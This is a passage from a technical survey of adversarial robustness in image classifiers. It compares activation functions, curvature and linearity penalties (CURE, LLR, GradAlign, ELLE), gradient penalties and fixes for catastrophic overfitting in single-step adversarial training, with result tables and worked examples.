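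| Activation | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Best test result with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | undefined | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

SiLU reduced the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 33 points to 7, but only by lowering accuracy on training images. Its robust accuracy on test images was no better than ReLU's, and was slightly worse with early stopping. On CIFAR-100, SiLU reached 24.3% against ReLU's 18.8% when training ran to the end, but both reached about 26% with early stopping, which suggests that low curvature acts mainly as a form of regularisation.

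An activation function doesn't have to be smooth to shrink the gap. LeakyReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from k to 1, and with k = 0.5 the gap shrank to 4 points. LiSHT, which equals t·tanh(t), is smooth but had the largest gap in the table. Its slope changes from about −1 to about 1, so how much the slope changes seems to matter as well as how abruptly.

### Which bend works best under strong attacks?

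Later research has not settled on one activation function. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites a separate study of training settings that also found smooth functions more robust than ReLU. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues compared eleven functions under adversarial training and preferred ReLU. Several others beat it in clean or robust accuracy, but none in both. The comparison relied on FGSM, so it doesn't establish how the functions rank under stronger attacks.

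*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) systematically varied the sharpness of the activation function's bend, measured by its largest second derivative, and tested robustness with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The networks included a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three methods of adversarial training. Robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and it fell above and below that range. The curves for three families of activation functions nearly coincided for values below 15, so the sharpness of the bend mattered more than the exact formula.

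SiLU has a value of 0.5, well below this range, which may explain why it did poorly on CIFAR-10. A sharper version, t/(1 + exp(−10t)), has a value of 5. Singla and colleagues had already found that it beat ReLU by 0.33 points with early stopping. Under strong attacks on CIFAR, the best choice therefore seems to be a smooth function that bends almost as abruptly as ReLU.

The evidence for the exact range is limited because Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting. The range must also depend on the size of the weighted sums, since a network with larger sums passes through the bend faster. Their explanation concerns how sharply the loss curves as the weights change during training, not how linear the network is in its input.

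### What happens when units become more linear?

Singla and colleagues' experiments also allow a more direct test of the 2014 hypothesis. The function t/(1 + exp(−βt)) approaches a straight line as β falls to zero, and LeakyReLU does so as k rises to 1. If linear units caused vulnerability, networks with small β or large k should lose more of their correct predictions under attack.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct predictions that survive the attack |
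|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 73.6% | 45.2% | 61% |
| β = 1 (SiLU) | 80.6% | 48.9% | 61% |
| β = 10 | 83.6% | 50.6% | 61% |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | 79.6% | 48.7% | 61% |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0 (ReLU) | 83.7% | 49.5% | 59% |
| LeakyReLU, k = −0.2 | 83.0% | 48.2% | 58% |

(ReLU's robust accuracy differs slightly from the earlier figure because the paper reports two values.)

The share hardly changes, and for LeakyReLU it is highest for the most linear version. When more linear units lower robust accuracy, they do so by making the network less accurate overall, not by making its correct predictions easier to overturn. But all these networks underwent adversarial training, which may compensate for any harm linear units do in normal training.

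In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) reduced non-linearity without adversarial training. They blamed "excess non-linearity" for poor robustness, the opposite of the 2014 explanation, which was that networks are too linear. They measured non-linearity by normalised curvature, which is the size of the loss's second derivatives divided by the length of its gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten therefore leaves the measure almost unchanged.

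Their activation function is log((1 + exp(βt))/2)/β. It approaches the straight line t/2 when β is small and ReLU when β is large. Training adjusts β in each layer and penalises large values, while further constraints limit how much each layer can amplify its input. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, under PGD with a Euclidean length of 0.1, were:

| Training | Average gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
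|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Cutting the curvature by almost three-quarters raised accuracy under attack by only 2 points, because the loss remained as steep as before. Penalising the length of the gradient raised accuracy by over 23 points. Once the gradient was short, lowering the curvature added another 2 points. However, the perturbations were small. Their length was 0.1, which is about a seventeenth of what ε = 8/255 allows if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

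The curvature figures also depend on how Srinivas and colleagues approximated ReLU in the standard network. They used softplus with α = 1,000, which confines each bend to a very narrow strip. The curvature measured at an image therefore depends heavily on whether the image lies in such a strip, and may be a poor guide to the network's behavior over the longer distance an attack covers.

These experiments count against the idea that the linearity of individual units causes adversarial examples. Making units more linear did little harm to robustness, and smooth functions helped mainly by improving training. The experiments are a weaker test of the claim that a whole network behaves almost linearly around an image, because many strongly curved units can still add up to a nearly linear network. Changing the activation function may therefore leave this near-linearity largely intact. Consistent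 with this, Montanari and Wu proved that a single gradient step fools wide random networks with almost any continuous activation function.

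## How does penalising the non-linearity of the loss make robust training cheaper?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it attacks every batch of images before each weight update. Ordinary training uses one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradients. Each step of the PGD attack adds another forward and backward pass, so training with k steps takes 2(k + 1) passes per update. That is 8 passes with 3 steps and 62 with 30, which is 31 times as many as ordinary training uses.

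Taking fewer attack steps reduces computation but weakens the attack, so the network may learn to resist only weak attacks. If the loss were linear across the perturbation ball, a single step would find the worst perturbation. Several training methods therefore add a penalty that makes the loss more linear, so that a short search, or none at all, is enough.

### Adversarial training straightens the loss

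The idea came from measuring what adversarial training does to a network. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took normally trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Before and after this fine-tuning, they computed the eigenvalues of H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input, at 100 test images. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Because exact second derivatives miss the jumps at region boundaries, they used the change in the gradient over a finite step h in direction z:

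Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

In the normally trained networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones. It also changed how much an attacker gained from taking more steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255:

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
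| Fine-tuned on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

In the normally trained network, almost every image has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, but FGSM fails to find one for more than a third of them. The gradient at the clean image is therefore a useful guide for most images but misleading for many. After fine-tuning, 20 steps of PGD do only 4 points better than FGSM.

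Qin and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. They then tested the networks with a much stronger attack and measured the linearity error γ, the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the ε-ball.

| PGD steps in training | Linearity error, order of magnitude | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
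| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a tangent that is off by 10 is no use for estimating the loss elsewhere in the ball. When trained with one or two attack steps, the networks learned to curve the loss so that the short attack failed. With four or more steps, the loss became nearly linear, and going from 4 steps to 16 added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

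These five networks fall into two groups that differ in both linearity and robustness, so the experiment can't show whether one causes the other. The direct test is to make the loss more linear without training on adversarial examples.

### How far away is the nearest adversarial example on a curved loss?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out what curvature should do if the loss near x is quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the label, g the gradient at x and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. Any perturbation that changes the label must then have a Euclidean length of at least

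(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The nearest adversarial example is at exactly this distance if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between these two directions averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

With c = 1, the formula gives these distances:

| Curvature ν | Distance if ‖g‖ = 1 | Distance if ‖g‖ = 0.5 |
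|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Halving the gradient of the loss doubles the distance to the nearest adversarial example when the loss is linear, but hardly increases it when the loss is strongly curved. A defence that only reduces the gradient at the clean image can therefore fail.

Along the most curved direction, a perturbation of length r raises the loss by about ‖g‖r + ½νr², so the steepness ‖g‖ matters more when the perturbation is short and the curvature ν matters more when it is long. This may be why Srinivas and colleagues gained only 2 points from lower curvature alone, since they tested short perturbations, of length 0.1.

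### CURE: matching the gradient one step away

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this into a training method, curvature regularisation (CURE), which is meant to shrink the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. If z is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, this sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖². This is because, in coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, ‖Hz‖² is the sum of λᵢ²zᵢ², where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue, and each zᵢ² averages 1.

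Estimating this average would take many random directions, each with its own backward pass, and most would contribute little because only a few eigenvalues are large. CURE uses a single direction that is likely to be strongly curved, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

The penalty is then the squared change in the gradient along that direction:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

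The penalty omits the factor 1/h², which would only rescale its weight in the training loss. The point x + hz lies on the line that FGSM follows. Single-step adversarial training would teach the network to classify that point correctly, whereas CURE only penalises the difference between the gradient there and the gradient at x.

The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, and CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning on a normally trained network. By comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put a strong attack at around ten backward passes per update, for a full training run from scratch. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

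| Training | ResNet-18, clean | WideResNet, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | WideResNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain this. Raising PGD to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients left it at 44.5%.

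The distance over which CURE straightens the loss is less clear. The step h grows to 1.5 during training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is nearly the length of a full FGSM step at ε = 8/255, which is 1.74. But the paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where 1.5 would be 0.3% of the length of the same FGSM step.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are robust because their loss has lower curvature. CURE's results support this, but its penalty also falls when the loss becomes less steep, so some of CURE's robustness may come from the smaller slope.

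### The local linearity regulariser

Qin and colleagues penalise the linearity error directly. By the bound they proved, a perturbation δ in the ball can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). The local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both terms. The training loss is

ℓ(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the tangent is furthest off, and λ and μ are weights chosen by trial. Each update works as follows:

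1. Compute the loss and its input gradient at the clean image.
2. Choose a random starting δ in the ball.
3. Move δ so that the gap |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| grows, keeping δ in the ball, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Add the two penalties at the final δ to the loss and update the weights.

The search in step 3 follows ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), up to sign. CURE penalises the same difference. It is zero at δ = 0, so the search would never move without a random start.

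Step 4 computes how the weights affect the input gradient, which requires second derivatives. In a ReLU network, a small change in the weights usually leaves the activation pattern at x unchanged, so these derivatives don't account for units that are about to switch. Qin and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus. Their networks have no linear regions, so "local linearity" here refers only to the tangent sense.

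### Why a shorter search is enough

To isolate the effect of the linearity penalty, Qin and colleagues set μ to zero and trained CIFAR-10 networks with very short searches:

| Search steps in training | Adversarial training, robust accuracy | Linearity penalty only, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 44.5% |

With two search steps, the local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalty gave about the same linearity error as adversarial training with 20 steps. Both methods depend on a search that can miss the worst point. In adversarial training, non-linearity that makes the attack miss that point lowers the training loss, whereas under LLR the same non-linearity raises the training loss whenever the search finds it. A one-step search apparently finds too little of this non-linearity.

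It may seem odd that a penalty on bending alone makes a network robust, since a straight loss can be steep. Qin and colleagues explain this with a second bound for the softmax loss:

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ(ε, x) + e)/p)

Here p is the probability the network gives the correct label, and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. The softmax loss curves when the class scores change relative to one another, even inside a single linear region of the network. It can stay straight only if these changes are small, so penalising curvature also flattens the loss. The bound is weak when p is close to zero, because the loss of a confidently misclassified image can rise steeply in an almost straight line.

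Adding the gradient penalty still helped. It raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

LLR's training loss can also fall without any gain in robustness. In the two-unit network at (2, 1) with ε = 0.6, halving the output f changes no predictions, so the same inputs are still adversarial examples, but γ drops from 0.50 to 0.16. With the weights Qin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 (2 on the loss, 4 on γ and 3 on the gradient term), the total training loss falls from 3.1 to 2.2. A low linearity error may therefore partly reflect a less confident network.

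### LLR on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet and tested them on the first 1,000 validation images. They attacked the networks by trying to raise the highest wrong-class score above the correct class's score, taking 200 gradient steps from each of 20 random starts.

| Method | ε | Search steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
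| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| LLR | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, LLR was more accurate than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. The 7.3-point gap is too large to be due to sampling error, since the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points. On 128 Google TPUv3 cores, training took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training.

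At 16/255, LLR matched adversarial training's accuracy on attacked images but was 13 points less accurate on clean ones. Qin and colleagues argue that this ε is too large for a sensible test, because the attack visibly removes objects from a photograph and adds faint new ones. It is also harder to keep the loss close to a single tangent over a ball four times as wide as the one at 4/255.

For CIFAR-10 they used a larger set of attacks. The strongest, Multi-Targeted, aims at each wrong class in turn, again with 200 steps and 20 random starts. The table compares it with a common 20-step attack at ε = 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities across the ball.

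| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker attack and third under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues suspect that some gradient masking remains in adversarially trained networks.

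All four networks have the same architecture, use softplus and follow a similar learning-rate schedule. Such details can make more difference than the choice of method. On a slightly smaller network, CURE scored 45.4% with this set-up, while the originally published version scored 37.6% under the same attack.

How much computation LLR saves also depends on the comparison. LLR used 10 to 15 search steps for its main CIFAR-10 results, so it saved little there. On ImageNet it used 2 steps, compared with 30 for adversarial training, but training was only five times faster because each update also includes a fixed amount of other computation. An LLR update takes roughly 11 passes, including those for second derivatives, compared with 62 for adversarial training. Adversarial training with 3 steps would need only 8. If so few steps are enough, LLR saves no computation, and Qin and colleagues' own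 CIFAR-10 networks were as robust with 4 steps as with 16.

### Penalising only the gradient

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* drops the search altogether. Its training loss is

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of pixel values. Apart from the weights, the second term is the rise in the loss that the tangent predicts for an FGSM step. The method therefore penalises the first term of Qin and colleagues' bound and ignores γ.

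Each update takes 5 passes, against 8 for adversarial training with three PGD steps and 2 for ordinary training. The measured times per batch were 1.85, 2.94 and 0.75 seconds. The tests used a Swin Transformer, a modern image network with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Linearity error |
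|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The linearity error here is Rocamora and colleagues' squared gap at random points in the ball, so the values aren't comparable with γ.

The gradient penalty recovers 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at ε = 4/255, and nearly all of it at smaller ε. At the clean images, the networks trained by the two methods have the same average gradient length (0.31) and nearly the same curvature relative to it (2.15 and 2.17). Away from those images, along the direction of an attack, curvature and steepness increase faster in the network trained with the gradient penalty. One would expect this weakness because the penalty controls the loss only at x.

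Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on large datasets, and ReLU seems to be a major reason. The same paper trained ResNet-50 networks with three activation functions and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255:

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 30.6% | 33.4% |

With ReLU, the gradient penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 17%. Replacing ReLU adds one or two points of accuracy to adversarial training but more than 23 to the gradient penalty, because only the penalty requires differentiating the gradient. The gradient penalty needs the least computation of these methods, but it is therefore poorly suited to piecewise linear networks.

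Another experiment in the paper suggests that the steepness and straightness of the loss don't explain all robustness. A network trained to make the gradient of a class score match the pattern of edges in the image, with no penalty on the gradient's length, kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. This was well below the other two robust networks but far above a normally trained one.

### How the methods fared under AutoAttack

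Many defences of that period turned out to be much weaker than their inventors had reported. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, retested 49 published models with AutoAttack, using the same settings for all of them. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. The results for the methods discussed here, on CIFAR-10, were:

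| Method | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% |

(The ε for TRADES was 0.031, slightly below 8/255.)

AutoAttack lowered the scores of all 49 models except LLR, mainly because Qin and colleagues had already tested LLR with an attack that takes more compute than AutoAttack. CURE lost about 3 points, the same as ordinary adversarial training. Straightening the loss therefore made both models more robust, and didn't just make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

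The results of AutoAttack's individual attacks don't support relying on a weak attack to test a network with a straight loss, though Qin and colleagues had also suggested that one is often enough. The first attack, which follows the gradient of the usual loss for 100 steps, left LLR with 55.7% accuracy, 2.9 points above the final figure. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the difference was 0.7 points. The loss doesn't distinguish between wrong classes, so an attack that targets each one separately can succeed when the loss's gradient points in a different direction, even if that gradient is nearly constant.

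### Why most leading models use other means

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its late-2020 edition, LLR was 21st on CIFAR-10 and CURE 35th. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces the top of a later ranking, from about 2024. The two best models there, both trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, reach 71.07% and 70.69%, which is 18 points above LLR and more than 32 above CURE.

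Extra data accounts for much of the progress. In RobustBench's 2020 table, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.87% with additional training images, and another from the same study scored 57.14% without them. An early 2022 list in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a ResNet-18 that scored 58.50% using generated images. This network is much smaller than the one Qin and colleagues trained with LLR, but it scored almost 6 points higher.

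Adversarial training also caught up without extra data. A 2020 study of overfitting in adversarial training reported a network that scores 53.42% under AutoAttack, slightly above LLR, though that network was larger. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* lists 59.56% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained Swin Transformer and 51.58% for a smaller version trained with the paper's own gradient penalty. LLR's 47.0% was measured on an older architecture with a different attack.

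These rankings don't compare the methods with equal data and network size, so they can't show that a linearity penalty would do worse under the same conditions. But there is now less reason to use one. Adversarial training with enough steps already makes the loss more linear, and by 2024 the strongest ImageNet recipe used only three steps. Compared with that, a linearity penalty saves little or no computation, and it still requires second derivatives and works best with smooth activation functions. It could save more when the alternative is single-step adversarial training, which can fail completely.

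## Can enforced linearity stop single-step adversarial training from collapsing?

Single-step adversarial training uses FGSM as its attack. It often works well at first, but the network can then lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, usually within one epoch, while still resisting FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

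Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed such a collapse while training a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero and its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so gradients within the ball no longer pointed in similar directions. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

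Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A weak multi-step attack did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. The images that became vulnerable first were mostly those that the network had classified with the smallest margins before the collapse.

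### What a network gains by bending the loss

As long as the loss is linear across the perturbation ball, training on FGSM images minimises the worst-case loss. But the training loss depends only on the point where the FGSM step ends. A network can lower this loss by becoming robust throughout the ball, or by changing the direction of the gradient at the clean image so that the step ends at a point where the loss is low.

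The two-unit network shows how much turning the gradient can lower the training loss. From (2, 1) with ε = 0.6, FGSM reaches (1.4, 0.4), where the loss is 0.91. Adding the two hidden units from the gradient-masking example reverses the gradient in a narrow strip around (2, 1). FGSM then moves to (2.6, 1.6), where the loss is 0.013. The training loss falls by a factor of 70, but the network is almost as vulnerable as before because the worst loss in the ball is still 0.88.

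In this example, the attack even lowers the loss from its value of 0.13 at the clean input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such inputs abnormal adversarial examples. A few appear in training before the collapse, and the thesis proposes a penalty on them that adds little computation.

*SORA* reports a related pattern in a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM is high at a step of 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. The network has learned to classify images correctly near the end of the training step, but not everywhere along it. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting and attributes it to training with a fixed, fairly large step that has little variety in length or direction.

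Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the loss of linearity to one of the four filters in a convolutional network with a single hidden layer. The network was trained at ε = 10/255 and collapsed in the same way as the ResNet. That one filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Its weights kept growing, so it dominated the output. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

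The filter destroys the alignment because noise changes which of its ReLUs are on. Most are off on a clean image, but small random noise turns on nearly half of them, so the gradient at the noisy image comes mostly from units that contributed nothing at the clean one. Suppose the filter has 1,000 units with equal output weights, of which 10 are on at the clean image and 500 at the noisy one, including the original 10. The cosine between the two gradients is 10/√(10 × 500), or 0.14. In the deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

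Single-step training works at first because random initial weights give a nearly linear loss. The ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85. A one-layer convolutional network with many filters and image patches provably has an alignment of at least 0.5 at initialisation.

### Random starts, shorter steps and more noise

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the ball. They draw η uniformly from [−ε, ε] for each pixel and use the perturbation

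δ = Π(η + α·sign(∇ₓℓ(x + η, y)))

where Π clips each entry to between −ε and ε, and the recommended step is α = 1.25ε. The random start requires no extra passes, so an epoch still costs about as much as two epochs of ordinary training. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were about as robust as those trained with PGD.

However, random starts only shift the problem to larger ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero.

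Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more diverse, since plain FGSM uses only the corners of the ball. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on ten-step PGD examples moved to the nearest corner. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners does not cause the collapse.

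Their own explanation was that random starts shorten the perturbation. In d dimensions, its typical Euclidean length is

√d·√(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. At ε = 8/255, that is like shortening the step to about 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD with the shorter step and 36.4% with the full step, while FGSM with random starts reached 45.6%. The loss stays closer to its linear approximation over a shorter step, but training with that step leaves the outer part of the ε-ball unprotected.

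This explanation does not extend to N-FGSM, which *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed. N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation, draws it from a range that can exceed ε, and does not clip the resulting perturbation. At a common setting of up to 2ε per pixel, the noise alone has a typical length of 1.15ε√d. The training perturbations are therefore longer than those of plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM usually avoids collapse at ordinary values of ε. It takes no more passes than FGSM training.

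### Penalties on lost linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty for disagreement between gradients:

λ·(1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x, y), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y)))

The point x + η is random, so GradAlign doesn't have to search for the worst point, unlike Qin and colleagues' local linearity regulariser. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the penalty doesn't directly make the loss flatter. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented collapse at every ε tested up to 32/255, and in 200-epoch training runs. But it roughly triples the training time of FGSM, because each weight update requires differentiating the input gradients.

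Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalised the gap between the loss and its tangent instead:

λ·|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ₓℓ(x)|, with λ = 0.5

They use one gradient step from a random start to look for a δ that increases both the classification error and this gap. They then train the network on the loss at x + δ plus the penalty, whereas Qin and colleagues use the loss at the clean image.

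Li and Yu's method reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as GradAlign's 44.1%. It took 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 3.3 for GradAlign and 1.3 for FGSM training. Li and Yu claim in their abstract to match ten-step adversarial training with 3% of the computation, but much of that saving comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Per epoch, their method took 11% as long as the ten-step method they tested.

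*Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELLE, which combines FGSM training with a penalty on the sampled linearity error described at the start. The penalty is the squared gap between the loss at x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, a random mix of two random points in the ball, and the value interpolated from the losses at those two points. For a smooth loss, the gap is approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along x_a − x_b, so ELLE penalises curvature in random directions without differentiating input gradients.

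We can work out one ELLE penalty on the two-unit network around (2, 1), again with ε = 0.6:

1. Let the two random points be x_a = (1.5, 0.6) and x_b = (2.5, 1.4), and let α = 0.5. Then x_c = (2, 1).
2. The outputs f at x_a, x_b and x_c are 0.3, 3.7 and 2, so the logistic losses are 0.554, 0.024 and 0.127.
3. A linear loss would have the value 0.5 × 0.554 + 0.5 × 0.024 = 0.289 at x_c.
4. The gap is 0.127 − 0.289 = −0.162, and its square is 0.026.

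On CIFAR-10, Abad Rocamora and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 5,000. That weight would be far too large for this example, but errors in image networks are much smaller. An error of 10⁻⁵, about that of the robust ImageNet networks in the previous section, adds 0.05 to the loss.

At the same three points, ELLE fails to detect the two extra units that defeat FGSM. Adding them slightly lowers the squared gap, to 0.023, because they barely change the loss outside their narrow strip. GradAlign would detect them, because its cosine term is zero without them and 1.71 with them for any random point outside the strip.

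ELLE processes three extra points per image, which takes more memory but little extra time. A full CIFAR-10 run took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for FGSM and 15.9 for GradAlign. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only after the linearity error becomes unusually high, then gradually reduces the penalty. At ε = 8/255, ELLE reached 42.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, ELLE-A 44.3%, GradAlign 44.7% and ten-step PGD training 47.0%.

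ELLE's advantage is largest under extreme conditions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. At ε = 26/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD collapsed to zero, while ELLE's was 14.3%. At the usual 8/255, N-FGSM was more accurate, at 41.9% to ELLE's 39.4%.

### Measuring linearity without enforcing it

The method that *SORA* proposes uses linearity to choose the length of the attack step. It compares the loss's slope along the attack direction at the start and end of the step. The ratio of the final slope to the initial one, averaged over recent batches, is v, which equals 1 for a linear loss. The maximum step for the next batch is

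α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed limit

where α₀ is a base step size. If the slope falls steadily from its initial value to v times that value over a distance α₀, it reaches zero at exactly α₀/(1 − v), where the loss peaks. For v = 0.5, the maximum step is 2α₀. Each pixel then gets its own random step between zero and the maximum, which prevents the network from fitting one fixed step length.

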